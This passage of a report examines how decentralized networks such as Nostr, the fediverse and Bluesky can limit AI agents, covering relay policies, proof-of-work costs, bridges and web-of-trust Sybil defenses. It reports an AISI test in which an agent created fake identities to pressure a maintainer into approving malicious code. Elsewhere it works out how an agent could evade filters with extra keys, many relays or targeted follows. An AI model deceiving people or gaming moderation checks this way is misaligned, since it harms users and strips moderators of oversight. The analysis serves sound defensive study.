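In the second row, declarations leave moderators with fewer bots to look for but don't make those bots easier to find. The detector still flags just as many people as before, so a flagged account is now only half as likely to be a bot. Declared accounts could still help by giving developers known examples of agents to train a detector on, although an agent trying to pass as a person may behave quite differently.

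Reducing false alarms would help more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of people instead of 5%, about 79% of the accounts it flagged in the first case would be bots. Moderators could also run a second test on every account the first one flags. If the second test were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 87% of the accounts flagged twice would be bots, but the two tests together would miss 38 of the 200 bots. The mistakes would probably overlap, though, since someone who schedules posts and writes formally might fail both a timing test and a text test.

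Suspending every account flagged by a detector like this would be reckless, because most would belong to people. Moderators could use the flags to decide which accounts to examine first, or ask the owners to add the label, as surfdude29 did. An honest deployer might agree, and a person flagged by mistake could say so.

The same detector's flags would be correct far more often at sign-up during an attack. When attempted sign-ups at datasci.social rose elevenfold, about ten in eleven may have come from bots. If so, more than 99% of the applications it flagged would be from bots. It would still wrongly flag one in twenty real applicants.

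## What can a Nostr relay refuse, and what does a refusal achieve?

A Nostr relay can refuse a post without determining whether a person or a program wrote it. Its operator can require everyone who posts to make a payment, complete a computation or be on a list. These options come from Nostr Implementation Possibilities (NIPs), which Kaiser (2026), in *Artio*, describes as crowdsourced specifications. Operators choose which optional NIPs their relays follow, so policies differ considerably between relays.

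### How a relay announces and enforces its rules

Nostr's *NIP-11 Relay Information Document* lets a relay publish a short file that lists its limits, fees, contact details and terms of service. The file for the relay nostr.wine, for example, lists a one-time fee of 18,888 satoshis and no proof-of-work requirement. (A satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, and 18,888 satoshis cost about $8.50 in late 2023.) Another relay, nostr.land, charges 4,000 satoshis every 30 days.

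These files are meant for software, so an AI agent can read them as easily as an app can and choose relays whose terms it meets. The files may be incomplete, because a relay may leave out any field and doesn't have to announce its ordinary spam filters.

A relay that refuses a post normally begins its reply with a standard word. Nostr's *NIP-01* includes "blocked", "rate-limited", "restricted" and "pow" (too little proof of work). An agent's program can react to each differently, for instance by waiting after "rate-limited" and trying another relay after "blocked".

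| Policy | What the relay checks | What an agent needs to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The user can sign a fresh challenge | Its own key pair |
| Payment | The key has paid | A wallet with some bitcoin |
| Allowlist | The key is on the relay's list | An invitation or approval |
| Rate limit | Recent posts from the key, or connections from the internet address | Patience, or more keys and addresses |
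| Proof of work | The post's hash starts with enough zeros | Computing time |
| Ban | The key, post or internet address is not on the ban list | A new key or address |

Nostr's *NIP-42 Authentication of clients to relays* describes how an app can log in to a relay. The relay sends the app a challenge, and the app signs a message containing the challenge and the relay's address. Posts are already signed, but login also identifies the key behind the connection, so the relay can control who reads. It could release private messages only to the people in the conversation, or serve only paying members. This is one of the few measures on any of these networks that can limit an agent that only collects what others write, though it works only on that relay and proves nothing about who holds the key.

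A relay can admit members by invitation. An optional Nostr specification lets it issue a different invitation code for each request, give codes only to certain users, or make them expire. Nostr's *NIP-86 Relay Management API* describes commands that let the operator ban a key, a single post, a type of post or an internet address. The operator can record a reason but doesn't have to.

Review of a relay's refusals is much weaker. A relay's information file can name a contact, but operators don't have to answer direct messages, so a user banned by mistake may get no explanation. The usual remedy is to use a different relay.

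### One relay's policy

Azzamo, which runs both free and paid relays, combines several of these measures. According to Azzamo's *Spam & Filtering*, payment is the most important. Users must buy "premium time" with bitcoin to post to the premium relay. The free relays limit how fast each key can post, in short bursts and over longer periods. Azzamo also prioritizes posts from keys that are well connected to keys it trusts, and may delay or drop posts from unknown keys.

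Azzamo lists high-frequency automated posting, near-identical posts, mass advertising, scams and deliberate overloading as spam. It doesn't filter by political views or personal opinions. An AI agent that pays, writes something new each time and posts at the pace of a talkative person would break none of these rules. Azzamo tunes its rate limits to allow normal use "while blocking automation", but rate limits can only detect fast automation.

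Limits per key also have a weakness on a network where keys are free. An agent limited to ten posts an hour could make ten keys and send a hundred. This is a good reason for Azzamo to use payment and connections as well.

Most of Azzamo's enforcement is automatic and silent, and nobody reviews ordinary cases. Azzamo openly accepts this in exchange for less manual moderation, and tells users who want no filtering to add other relays. That is reasonable for a business whose users have many alternatives, but an honest user who trips a filter may not find out.

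For *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network*, Wei and Tyson (2024) collected data from 712 relays in the second half of 2023 and found that only 87 required payment. About a third of those 87 charged less than 1,000 satoshis, then about 45 cents. Wei and Tyson concluded that these small fees were meant to keep spammers out, since they could hardly cover the cost of running a relay.

Like membership fees on the fediverse, these charges deter bulk spammers more than a single agent. A spammer who loses a key with every ban would pay $450 for a thousand keys, or about $8,500 at nostr.wine's price, while an agent that keeps its key pays once.

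### Reports and labels

Nostr users can report accounts and posts, but no central team receives the reports. Under Nostr's *NIP-56 Reporting*, a report is a signed public post, and each relay or app decides what to do with it. The reporter picks one of seven types: nudity, malware, profanity, illegal, spam, impersonation or other. None is specifically for AI agents that hide what they are, though the reporter can attach a more specific label from another vocabulary.

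The specification suggests that an app could blur an account's pictures once three or more of the reader's friends have reported it for nudity. It advises relays not to act automatically on reports, because reports are easy to game. Anyone can create a thousand keys and report the same person with each one. Relay operators can instead rely on reports from moderators they trust.

In June 2025 a Nostr user who writes as Static Drifter complained about an account that had 128 spam reports from different accounts. The only relay where Static Drifter could find the reported account's posts belonged to Damus, which didn't support reporting. A relay operator who saw those reports would still have had to find out whether they came from 128 people or from one person with 128 keys.

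The team behind the app Nos has tried to make reports more useful. It runs a bot to which users can privately send suspicious posts. According to its documentation, *reportinator server*, the bot checks each post with an OpenAI tool, sends posts the tool doesn't flag to human reviewers, and publishes reports that any app can use. Nos' *our vision for decentralized moderation* argues for a shared vocabulary of reports and labels, partly because Apple and Google require moderation in the apps they distribute and relay owners have to obey local law.

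Nostr readers, like Bluesky readers, can choose whose labels to apply, according to *Graffiti* (2025), a paper on a different design for social apps. But Nostr has no company whose labels most readers get by default, so a Nostr label reaches fewer people unless popular apps adopt it.

### How much does proof of work cost an agent?

Proof of work is older than Nostr. In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed discouraging junk mail by requiring senders to do a moderately hard computation for each email, and in 1997 Back proposed a system called Hashcash, according to *Hashcashed Reputation with Application in Designing Watchtowers* (2020).

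Nostr's *NIP-13 Proof of Work* applies the idea to posts. The app adds a counter to the post and computes the post's hash, a long string of bits that looks random. It then changes the counter and recomputes the hash until the hash starts with at least *d* zeros, where *d* is called the difficulty. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so this takes about 2^*d* attempts on average. *bitcoin proof of work* (Cook, 2025) explains this for the similar computation behind Bitcoin. The relay can check the result by computing just one hash.

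Suppose a phone makes a million attempts a second, and an agent's deployer has hardware that is a thousand times faster:

| Difficulty | Average attempts | Phone | Faster hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 28 bits | 268 million | 4 minutes 28 seconds | 0.27 seconds |
| 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes | 1.07 seconds |

At 28 bits, a person posting from a phone waits four and a half minutes on average, while the agent waits about a quarter of a second, which is probably less time than its model took to write the text. About one post in twenty takes more than three times the average, which on the phone is over 13 minutes.

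The relay can't fix this by changing the difficulty, because every extra bit doubles the work for both the agent and the person with the phone. If the relay set the difficulty so that the agent needed a minute for each post, the person would need nearly 17 hours.

Proof of work is more useful against floods. A million posts at 28 bits would occupy the faster hardware for about three days, while the same posts without proof of work would take almost no computing. An agent that writes a hundred posts a day would need only 27 seconds of computing.

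NIP-13 guards against spammers who rely on luck. Someone who aims for 30 bits of proof of work on a huge number of posts will reach 40 bits on about one in a thousand. The app should therefore write its target into the post before it starts the work, so that a reader who requires 40 bits can reject a post that aimed for 30 and got lucky. The example post in the specification aimed for 20 bits and reached 21.

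Phone users can also pay a service to compute the proof of work for them, without giving it their secret key. This would reduce waiting times and save battery, but it turns proof of work into a small fee, and an agent can use the same service. Specialized Bitcoin mining chips would be far faster than ordinary hardware if they could do this computation, but a Nostr user called provoost thinks they probably can't.

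Relays seem to make little use of proof of work in practice. dikaios1517, who wrote an overview of spam filters on Nostr, knew of no relay that required it at the time. This was probably because few apps could do the computation and it would drain people's phone batteries.

### What are the odds that every relay refuses?

Now suppose that Ana, an AI agent, sends a post to 20 relays, and that each one refuses it with probability 0.9. If the relays decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%. So there is an 88% chance that at least one relay accepts the post, even though each is very likely to turn it away. In general, with *n* relays and a refusal probability of *p*:

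chance that at least one relay accepts = 1 − *p*^*n*

| Relays tried | Each refuses 90% of the time | Each refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

Trying 20 or even 50 relays is realistic. Wei and Tyson found each post on 34.6 relays on average, and half of all posts on more than 14. When they simulated removing the 30 relays with the most posts, over 90% of posts were still available somewhere. Removing the top 50 left about 71% available. The network has changed since 2023, but the simulation shows how many operators would have had to act together to erase a typical post.

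The assumption that relays decide independently matters a great deal, though. Relays may use the same filtering software, the same list of banned keys or the same measure of trust, and a court order may apply to every relay in one country. Even relays that filter separately will tend to refuse the same obvious spam. If all 20 relays followed one shared filter that refused the post with probability 0.9, Ana's chance of getting it accepted by any relay would be only 10%. If ten shared the filter and the other ten decided independently, it would be about 69%.

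Shared filters would therefore make Nostr's moderation much more effective, but whoever controlled them would gain some of the power that the protocol's designers wanted to avoid. As with shared sign-up scores, a mistake would also exclude an innocent person from many places at once.

Ana's deployer can get around even a perfect shared filter by running a relay, which anyone may do. The deployer's relay will accept everything Ana sends, so the post will exist somewhere, but it might have very few readers.

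### Acceptance without an audience

Nostr relays don't pass posts to each other, so a reader sees a post only if their app checks a relay that has it. Suppose Ana sends a post to 20 relays, and each independently has a 10% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If Ben's app checks only three of those relays, the chance that at least one of them has the post is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

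*Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) notes that two Nostr users can exchange replies only if they have at least one relay in common. This makes it hard to predict who will see which message.

Popular relays matter more than the simple calculation suggests. The largest relay in Wei and Tyson's data held 73% of all posts. The developers of Wisp, a Nostr app for Apple devices, say most apps still rely on a handful of "mega-relays". If that is right, an agent banned from a few of these would lose much of its audience, but it might lose very little if a hundred small relays banned it.

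Wisp instead uses the relay lists that authors publish under NIP-65, so if Ben follows Ana, the app should find Ana's posts even on an obscure relay. A relay's ban on an agent therefore has much less effect on people who have chosen to follow it. Wei and Tyson's simulations suggest that an app wouldn't need to search widely. For 90% of authors, the four or five relays with the most of their posts together had all of them.

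Relay refusals work fairly well against harassment and spam replies, but poorly against an agent with willing followers. An agent's unwanted reply can reach someone who doesn't follow the agent only if it is on a relay where that person's app looks for replies. A person who reads replies only from a strict paid relay is therefore unlikely to be bothered by an agent that the relay has banned.

### Clawstr, a forum for agents

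In early 2026 the developer Alex Gleason and colleagues launched Clawstr, a forum for AI agents on Nostr, as an alternative to the centrally run Moltbook. In *Clawstr*, Gleason criticizes Moltbook for leaking users' email addresses and for requiring every agent to have a human "babysitter" with a linked Twitter account. On Clawstr, an agent generates its own key pair and can post without asking anyone for permission.

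Clawstr looks like Reddit, with communities called "subclaws" for topics such as programming and video games. Agents can vote on posts and pay each other in bitcoin. Each post is an ordinary Nostr post with added tags that give the web address of its subclaw and label the author as AI. Other Nostr apps can display these posts, which would remain on the relays if Clawstr's website closed.

According to Clawstr's project page, people can read but only AI agents can post. The protocol can't enforce this because the AI label is just two tags. A person who adds them to a post will look like an agent, and an agent can leave them out when it posts elsewhere on Nostr. The label helps Clawstr sort posts from cooperative users, but it is no better as proof than the automation labels on other networks.

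Gleason writes that no central authority can suspend an agent's account on Clawstr, and that an agent whose content one relay rejects can publish to another. Both are true of Nostr in general. Clawstr's instructions to agents include the stronger claim "Censorship impossible" and refer to thousands of relays. But an agent's posts are only on the relays that it sends them to and that accept them. Wei and Tyson's source listed 911 relays that had been online at least once in late 2023, and even if there are now several thousand, most readers won't query more than a few. Clawstr could also decline to show an agent's posts on its own website, which would matter a lot to an agent whose audience is mainly there.

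Oversight is harder on Clawstr because agents aren't linked to human accounts. Moltbook's link gave anyone investigating a misbehaving agent a place to start, whereas a Clawstr key pair doesn't identify anyone. Gleason's complaint about the link is still fair, because it was part of a central store of personal data that proved insecure. Clawstr solves this privacy problem by not collecting the information, and deployers can choose whether to identify themselves.

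Deployers may also have trouble regaining control. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) notes that Clawstr doesn't specify how to replace an agent's key while keeping its identity. If someone steals the key, the deployer can open a new account and warn people, but the thief can keep posting from the old one. Clawstr also doesn't specify how a deployer can give an agent limited authority that others can check.

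The evidence of what agents have done there since is only anecdotal. The Nostr developer JeffG saw them discuss key rotation, reputation systems and ways to check whether their behavior was drifting from their principles. JeffG described the conversations as unscripted, but Li's study of Moltbook is a reason for caution, because it is hard to tell from outside how much a person directed them.

Other exchanges were less impressive. An agent named "TED - mike's Claw" welcomed a newcomer and asked what it was building. Another agent, forgemaster, replied with what looks like its private working notes, beginning "Alright, the user is working on Clawstr and wants to introduce themselves." It did almost the same under another copy of the greeting. This is harmless, but it suggests nobody was checking the agent's posts. None of these observers counted the active agents, so their accounts don't show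 whether Clawstr has kept growing.

### How bridges carry posts past a ban

A post accepted by a permissive relay can spread beyond Nostr. In May 2024 a spammer published posts promoting Donald Trump on Nostr. One bridge copied them to the fediverse, and a second bridge, Bridgy Fed, copied them from there to Bluesky. *Last Week in Fediverse* (2024) observed that spam tends to come from places where people can create accounts in bulk, which is especially easy on Nostr.

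The newsletter named Mostr as the first bridge, but Mostr's developers said in a statement reposted by Newton (2024) that the spam had come through momostr.pink, an unrelated bridge. Mostr had a filter that should catch duplicate posts.

The developers also blamed several major fediverse servers, including mastodon.social, for blocking Mostr as soon as it launched on the grounds that Nostr was unregulated. According to the statement, mastodon.social's moderators suggested to one user that people who wanted a bridge should host their own, and momostr.pink was one such bridge. Mostr's developers had an interest in blaming the servers, and a spammer might have found another route anyway. Still, the servers had blocked a bridge that filtered spam, which did not stop posts from arriving through one that let the spam through.

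Bluesky's moderators could remove only the copies, as with other bridged accounts. The spammer could replace a blocked account for free by generating a new key.

### The pro-Russian network of 2025

A more persistent campaign began on Mastodon. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) describes accounts IFTAS had tracked since September 15, 2025. Some posed as news organizations such as BBC News and Euronews, and they linked to pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram. IFTAS thought the accounts might belong to Portal Kombat, the operation it later saw registering accounts directly on the AT Protocol.

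The accounts typically posted nothing for up to a week after registration, and sometimes for longer. Many of them followed Bridgy Fed's account before any other. Following it is how a Mastodon user asks the bridge to copy their posts to Bluesky. On Bluesky, the copies looked like posts from many independent sources.

The number of known accounts kept rising even though IFTAS was contacting the servers that hosted them:

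| Date | Known accounts |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2025 | 571 |
| November 21, 2025 | More than 750 |
| January 16, 2026 | More than 1,400 |
| April 17, 2026 | 2,500 |

Some administrators refused to remove the accounts or didn't respond, and other servers had no active administrator. In November IFTAS shifted its focus to a denylist of abandoned servers, and by January it had stopped reporting accounts one by one because doing so took too long. In a reply to a reader, it estimated that about 40% of the known accounts were still online and that only about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers. When asked, IFTAS said a decentralized system would react "not very well" to such attacks.

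IFTAS describes the campaign as low-cost automation and doesn't claim that AI agents ran it. An agent could use the same route, though, and would probably avoid some of the clumsier signs, such as posts that stopped mid-sentence.

### What can a bridge's operator block?

A bridge copies every post that crosses it, so its operator can refuse an account, a whole server or any post that matches a pattern. One refusal stops all the copies the bridge would have made of the refused posts, which is more than most single servers or relays can achieve. The original account and its posts stay where they are.

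Bridge operators are also well placed to notice coordinated accounts. On Mastodon, the pro-Russian accounts were scattered over many servers, and each administrator saw only a few. According to IFTAS, their matching usernames, schedules and themes were easier to spot on Bluesky, where the copies appeared together. A bridge's operator could look for the same patterns before copying anything, and could sensibly start with new accounts that follow only the bridge. Some of those will belong to people who joined Mastodon mainly to reach friends on Bluesky, so the operator would need to check for other signs too.

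Users also have some control. A New Social, the organization behind Bridgy Fed, has added a command that lets users block several accounts at once by messaging the bridge. People on the fediverse can also subscribe to Bluesky blocklists through the bridge, so a list compiled on one network can protect readers on another, although any mistakes in the list will affect them too.

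## Can filtering by who follows whom keep AI agents out?

Readers and relays can also ignore every account that has no connection to people they already trust. This kind of filter, called a web of trust, can use follows, invitations or other forms of vouching as connections. It is easy to build on Nostr because users publish their follow lists as signed posts that any app can read. OpenSats' *Web of Trust* lists Amethyst, Damus and Coracle among the apps that include one.

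### Counting followers outward

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose one or more starting accounts. A relay's owner usually starts with their own.
2. Count outward. The accounts the owner follows are one step away, and the accounts those people follow are two steps away.
3. Set a threshold, such as a minimum number of followers within the trusted group.
4. Hide or refuse posts from everyone else.

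bitvora's *WoT Relay*, free software for running such a relay, has sample settings that require three followers and recalculate the network every 24 hours. Wisp offers its users a stricter filter, which shows accounts up to two steps away only if they have at least ten mutual followers. A Nostr user called dcs describes relay software that can admit only the accounts its owner follows, or reach out three levels and admit thousands.

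Now suppose that a relay's owner trusts 500 people, and that Ana, an AI agent, can post there once three of them follow it. If each person follows Ana with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance that Ana passes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^500 − 500*p*(1 − *p*)^499 − 124,750*p*²(1 − *p*)^498

The three subtracted terms are the chances that Ana has no followers, exactly one, and exactly two. The table also gives the results for thresholds of one and ten:

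| Chance that each person follows Ana | One follower needed | Three needed | Ten needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 1.4% | Almost 0% |
| 0.3% | 78% | 19% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 88% | 3% |
| 2% | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 54% |

With a threshold of three, Ana almost always fails if one person in a thousand is willing to follow it, and usually passes if one in a hundred is. A threshold of ten would keep Ana out in both cases, but it would also keep out a real newcomer with five friends on the relay. A larger trusted group also helps Ana. With 5,000 people in the group and a threshold of three, Ana passes about 88% of the time if each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of following it.

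In practice people don't decide independently. They notice accounts that their friends follow, so Ana's first follower makes a second more likely.

The filter therefore depends on how readily people follow an account. Hardly anyone follows one that advertises cryptocurrency to strangers, but an agent that answers technical questions well or is pleasant to talk to can earn three followers honestly, even if it says it is an AI.

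### Spreading trust through the graph

Instead of counting followers equally, a filter can give more weight to those who are themselves well trusted. PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised to rank web pages, does this. Imagine someone who starts at Ben's account, picks a random account from his follow list, then picks one from that account's list, and so on. At each step there is a 15% chance of jumping back to Ben. An account's score is the share of time this wanderer spends there:

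score of an account = 0.15 × start + 0.85 × the sum, over its followers, of (follower's score ÷ number of accounts that follower follows)

Here "start" is 1 for Ben and 0 for everyone else. This version is called personalized PageRank because the scores depend on which account the calculation starts from. Vertex, a service for Nostr apps, computes these scores, according to OpenSats.

The formula limits what an attacker can gain by making fake accounts. Trust enters a group of fakes only when someone outside the group follows one of them. It can then circulate within the group, but 15% is lost at every step, so the group's total score is at most 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7 times, the trust that enters. Ten thousand fakes would share that total. If nobody connected to Ben follows any of them, they all score zero, however much they follow each other. Bulk followers like those that Post-X Society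 detected would add nothing to an account's score.

An agent with only one account doesn't have to share. It receives all the trust that its followers pass on.

### What have researchers proved about fake accounts?

The number of fake accounts matters because an agent can create its own supporters. In July 2026, an AI agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created several fake identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though it had open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off.

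Computer scientists have worked on Sybil attacks like this for two decades. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) proposed a defense, *SybilGuard*, that uses links between people who trust each other. Each account randomly pairs its incoming links with outgoing ones and keeps those pairings fixed. A route that arrives by one link always leaves by its partner, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. To check Ana, Ben's software sends a route along each of his links and accepts her if enough of those routes meet a route from Ana.

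Routes from two honest people will probably meet. A fake account's route can reach the honest part of the network only over an attack link, which is a link that an honest person has granted to the attacker. All the routes that cross the same attack link merge, and the method accepts at most one account for each position along the merged route. So if the attacker has *g* attack links and routes are *w* steps long, then with high probability:

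fake accounts that Ben accepts ≤ *g* × *w*

In a simulated network of a million accounts, *w* was about 2,000. Ten careless people could therefore let in as many as 20,000 fakes, which is a weak guarantee, but the limit holds even if the attacker makes a billion. Later methods do much better. Yu, in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, compares several:

| Method | Fake accounts accepted per attack link | Main limitation |
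|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | Up to the route length | Made obsolete by SybilLimit |
| SybilLimit | 10 to 20 in tests on networks of about 100,000 to a million people | Rejected about 5% of honest people |
| Gatekeeper | Grows with the logarithm of the number of attack links | Needs an evenly balanced network |
| SumUp | About one | Needs a map of the whole network, and few accounts seeking approval |
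| SybilInfer | No proven limit | Needs a map of the whole network |

No method that filters by who follows whom can exclude every fake account. Yu explains that if an attacker adds only a few fakes for each attack link (a connection between a fake account and a real one), the network keeps a normal shape, which is all these methods examine. An AI agent with one account and a few real followers fits this case. The proofs limit how many more accounts its deployer can create for it, but they don't help anyone exclude the first one.

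### Is a follow a strong enough link?

The proofs also assume that attack links are scarce. In SybilGuard, a link joins people, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. They exchange a secret key in advance, for instance by phone, and each person is limited to perhaps 30 friends. Yu considers even Facebook friendships too weak. Following someone on Nostr or Bluesky takes one tap and doesn't require their agreement.

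SybilLimit's guarantee holds only if the number of attack links is far smaller than the number of honest people divided by the length of the random walks. With walks of 20 steps, a network of 50,000 people could tolerate only well under 2,500 attack links. If every follow counted as a link, one popular agent could exceed that limit. The suspected Bluesky bot alexavee.me had more than 5,000 followers.

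The researchers also assume that the honest part of the network is "fast-mixing", meaning a short random walk from anywhere can end up almost anywhere else. This assumption conflicts with the demand for strong trust. *Sybil Defenses in Mobile Social Networks* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) reports growing evidence that some real networks don't mix quickly, especially when only strong ties count. Adding casual follows should make a network mix faster, but those are the follows an agent can easily get.

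Some newer guarantees also rely on assumptions that a careful agent is even less likely to meet. *Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) describes SybilSCAR, a method that has a tighter limit than its predecessors if the attacker's links are random. But an agent can choose to befriend people who readily follow back, or whose own follows carry a lot of weight.

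An attacker who steals an established account doesn't have to build connections. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) calls SybilGuard and SybilLimit highly vulnerable when an attacker compromises well-connected accounts, because the attacker gains all their links. The spammers who hijacked old fediverse accounts in October 2026 could have passed a follower threshold in the same way.

In 2011, Yu suggested estimating the strength of a tie from how people interact, such as whether they chat regularly or discuss personal topics. Jay proposes something similar for Nostr in *Conceptualizing the Banyan Relay*, basing trust on engagement instead of follow lists, which people often compile at random. This would filter out accounts that someone followed once and forgot. But a language model can chat with thousands of people about their personal lives every day, so engagement is now weaker evidence of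 a human friendship than it was in 2011.

### What happened when relay owners tried it

Relay owners have already had trouble with contacts who follow bots. Accioly (2025), who runs a relay with a trust filter, unfollowed several people for this reason. bitvora's software has a setting to ignore the follow lists of people "who follow too many bots and ruin the WoT".

Unfollowing a friend who follows bots may also remove the friend's access to the relay. Accioly proposed levels of trust instead. An unknown account could post if it was followed by one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people. Someone at the "never" level could still post, but their follows wouldn't help other accounts gain access. This makes sense because a person can be worth reading and still follow bots indiscriminately.

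These anecdotes don't establish how many bots got through or whether any were AI agents. *The Dataset*, from a scoring service, reports that a PageRank cutoff of 10 out of 100 removes roughly 90% of spam and keeps nearly all legitimate accounts, based on an index of 51,551 accounts and 622,402 follows.

There are good reasons to doubt that figure. The service doesn't explain how it decided which accounts were spam. Its signs of a fake account include having followers with almost no PageRank, and if it used those signs to define spam, a PageRank cutoff would naturally perform well. The same analysis describes followers as almost equally distributed, although the average account in its index has about 12 and Jack Dorsey's has about 8,500. Even if the 90% is right, it measures how well the filter catches spam, so an agent that people enjoy reading wouldn't be counted as either spam or an error.

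### What happened to PGP's web of trust?

The term "web of trust" comes from PGP, a system from the early 1990s for encrypting and signing email. Its users met at "key-signing parties" and signed each other's keys, so that a stranger could trust a key if someone they already trusted had signed it. Signers vouched that a key belonged to a particular person, but not that the person was honest or worth reading.

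Public servers distributed the keys along with any signatures that people uploaded. In 2019 an attacker attached about 55,000 bogus signatures to the key of one developer, who describes the consequences in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*. Afterward, GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, usually couldn't import the key from the servers. On computers that already had the flooded key, checking one of the developer's signatures in the programming tool Git took 145 seconds of computing time instead of less than one.

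GnuPG's developers responded that July by making the program ignore all signatures from key servers by default (Koch, 2019, *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*). Werner Koch, GnuPG's main developer, had already given up on the web of trust. He thought only technical people could understand it, that it exposed who had met whom and that it couldn't grow large enough, according to a reader's comment on LWN (2019), a news site about free software.

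The web of trust survived where a small group still needed it. The Arch Linux project used PGP signatures to check its packagers' keys, so Schwartz (2019) wrote a change in *pacman-key* that switched the web of trust back on for that purpose.

Nostr avoids the weakness that the attacker used. Each follow is stored in the follower's own list, so 55,000 strangers can't make Ana's or Ben's key any larger. A filter that starts from Ben and reads outward doesn't need to read the strangers' lists. But Nostr shares the privacy problem that bothered Koch, since anyone can read who follows whom. A deployer can use that data to work out which three follows an agent needs.

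### What happened on Freenet?

Freenet, an anonymous network built to resist censorship, is a closer precedent for social media. Spammers flooded its forum Frost for months, until people spent so much time ignoring spam that useful discussion mostly stopped. Nobody could ban the spammers, so developers built a web of trust.

Freenet's software lets users give each other positive or negative trust values. It combines these into a score, giving more weight to people closer to the reader, and doesn't download anything from accounts that score as spammers. A reader's own judgment always overrides the score.

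Zwillingssterns Weltenwald's *The Freenet Web of Trust keeps communication friendly with actual anonymity* compares three discussion systems that ran side by side for a decade. Frost, which had no trust filter, was full of spam and insults, while the two systems with one were friendly even when people strongly disagreed. The article's author, Arne Babenhauserheide, advocates Freenet, and polite users may simply have moved to the filtered systems. The comparison is still encouraging because everyone was anonymous and anyone could make another identity.

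The success also had limits. *The Freenet social trust graph extracted from the Web of Trust* (Babenhauserheide, 2017) later added a snapshot from November 2020, when the web of trust had been under attack for half a year. And Freenet's filter was meant to stop people who behaved badly in public, so an AI agent that posted politely would have collected positive trust like anyone else.

### Newcomers and isolated people

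These filters can't distinguish a real person who has just joined from a fake account, because neither has any links. Yu reports that SybilLimit's tests left out everyone with fewer than five links, which in some networks is over half of the people. Yu argues that a real system would ask newcomers to make five links, and that until then they could adopt the judgments of one person they trusted. Newcomers to a file-storage system would still get a useful service this way. On a social network, they could read, but others would ignore their posts, which would make it hard to meet five people.

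Designers have come up with several ways to let newcomers in:

- On Freenet, newcomers solve captchas to become visible to a few people, who can then endorse them. Agents may soon find this easier than people do.
- Five (2026), a Nostr user, proposes a "bootstrapper" account that helps newcomers get started, and a switch that shows readers what the filter has hidden. If the account vouches for everyone, it vouches for agents too.
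- ContextVM's *wotrlay*, another Nostr relay program, lets accounts post more as their trust score rises. This slows newcomers down without silencing them, though a patient agent can wait as well.
- Pyramid, a relay by Nostr's creator fiatjaf, gives each member a fixed number of invitations and makes them responsible for everyone who descends from those invitations.

Invitations seem the strongest of these, because members risk their own membership when they invite someone. The relay's main administrator can remove a whole branch at once, so a member who invites a hundred bots loses all of them, but this can also remove innocent people. If everyone on a branch has invited five others, removing one member also removes 5 people one level down, 25 below them and 125 below those. As on the fediverse, invitations also exclude anyone who doesn't know a member.

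Like newcomers, established members of small communities can be wrongly filtered out, because a group with many links inside and few to the outside looks like a cluster of fakes. *SybilShield* (2013), which proposes a way to reduce such errors, reports that earlier methods rejected honest people more often in networks made up of several communities. *The Freenet social trust graph* maps about 13,000 Freenet identities, including communities that depend on a single member for their trusted connection to the rest of the network. If that member leaves, readers elsewhere could stop seeing everyone else in the community.

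Starting from several accounts in different communities reduces this risk but gives an agent more places to enter, so whoever picks the accounts has to balance the two risks. Yu argues that each person should compute trust from their own position. An attacker can ruin any one person's results by surrounding them with attack links, but can't do this to everybody. If the whole network relied on the judgments of a few trusted people, the attacker would only need to surround those few.

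Nostr's scoring services partly bring back that weakness. Computing scores takes work, so apps may use a service's scores instead of calculating their own. Relatr, for example, calculates each set of scores from the perspective of one account. Anyone can run another copy with a different starting account, and an optional Nostr standard lets readers choose among services. Most people, though, will probably keep their app's default.

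### Do groups close in on themselves?

Readers who see only posts from people their friends follow may stop meeting anyone who disagrees with them. The filter can make this worse over time, since people can't follow accounts they never see. One observer had the impression that anarchists and religious zealots on Freenet argued without trouble while using such filters, but Freenet's population was small and unusual. A filter that hides only strangers' replies would do less harm than one that also hides strangers from search and recommendations.

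People can also revoke trust. Welshman's *Web of Trust (WOT)*, documentation for a library for Nostr developers, describes a score that rises when people in the reader's network follow an account and falls when they mute it. Muting lets a group react after an agent becomes a nuisance, but it also lets a hostile group hide someone from others. Under Accioly's proposal, reports from three marginally trusted people would be enough to blacklist an account from his relay.

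### An account can be wanted without being safe

People mute others for many reasons, so one person's judgment may be useful on some questions but not others. Mike Dilger, a Nostr developer, gives the example of trusting someone to identify spam but not offensive content. Most follow-based scores combine every kind of follow into one number, although people follow some accounts because they are funny or well informed and others to keep an eye on them.

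These reasons have little to do with whether an AI agent is safe. Ana's followers see its posts, but they normally can't see its instructions, what other accounts it controls, or who can change its behavior. Yu and colleagues warned that a history of good behavior isn't enough against Sybil attacks, because fake identities can behave well at first and later do more damage than their earlier help was worth. An agent's deployer could likewise spend a year building an audience and then replace the model or sell the account, and the followers would remain until they noticed.

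Ben may be right to follow Ana for its reports of train delays. If a relay admits Ana because Ben and two others follow it, those follows show that three people like the reports, but they don't show what Ana does with its email account.

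## If no network can remove an agent, who can still stop it?

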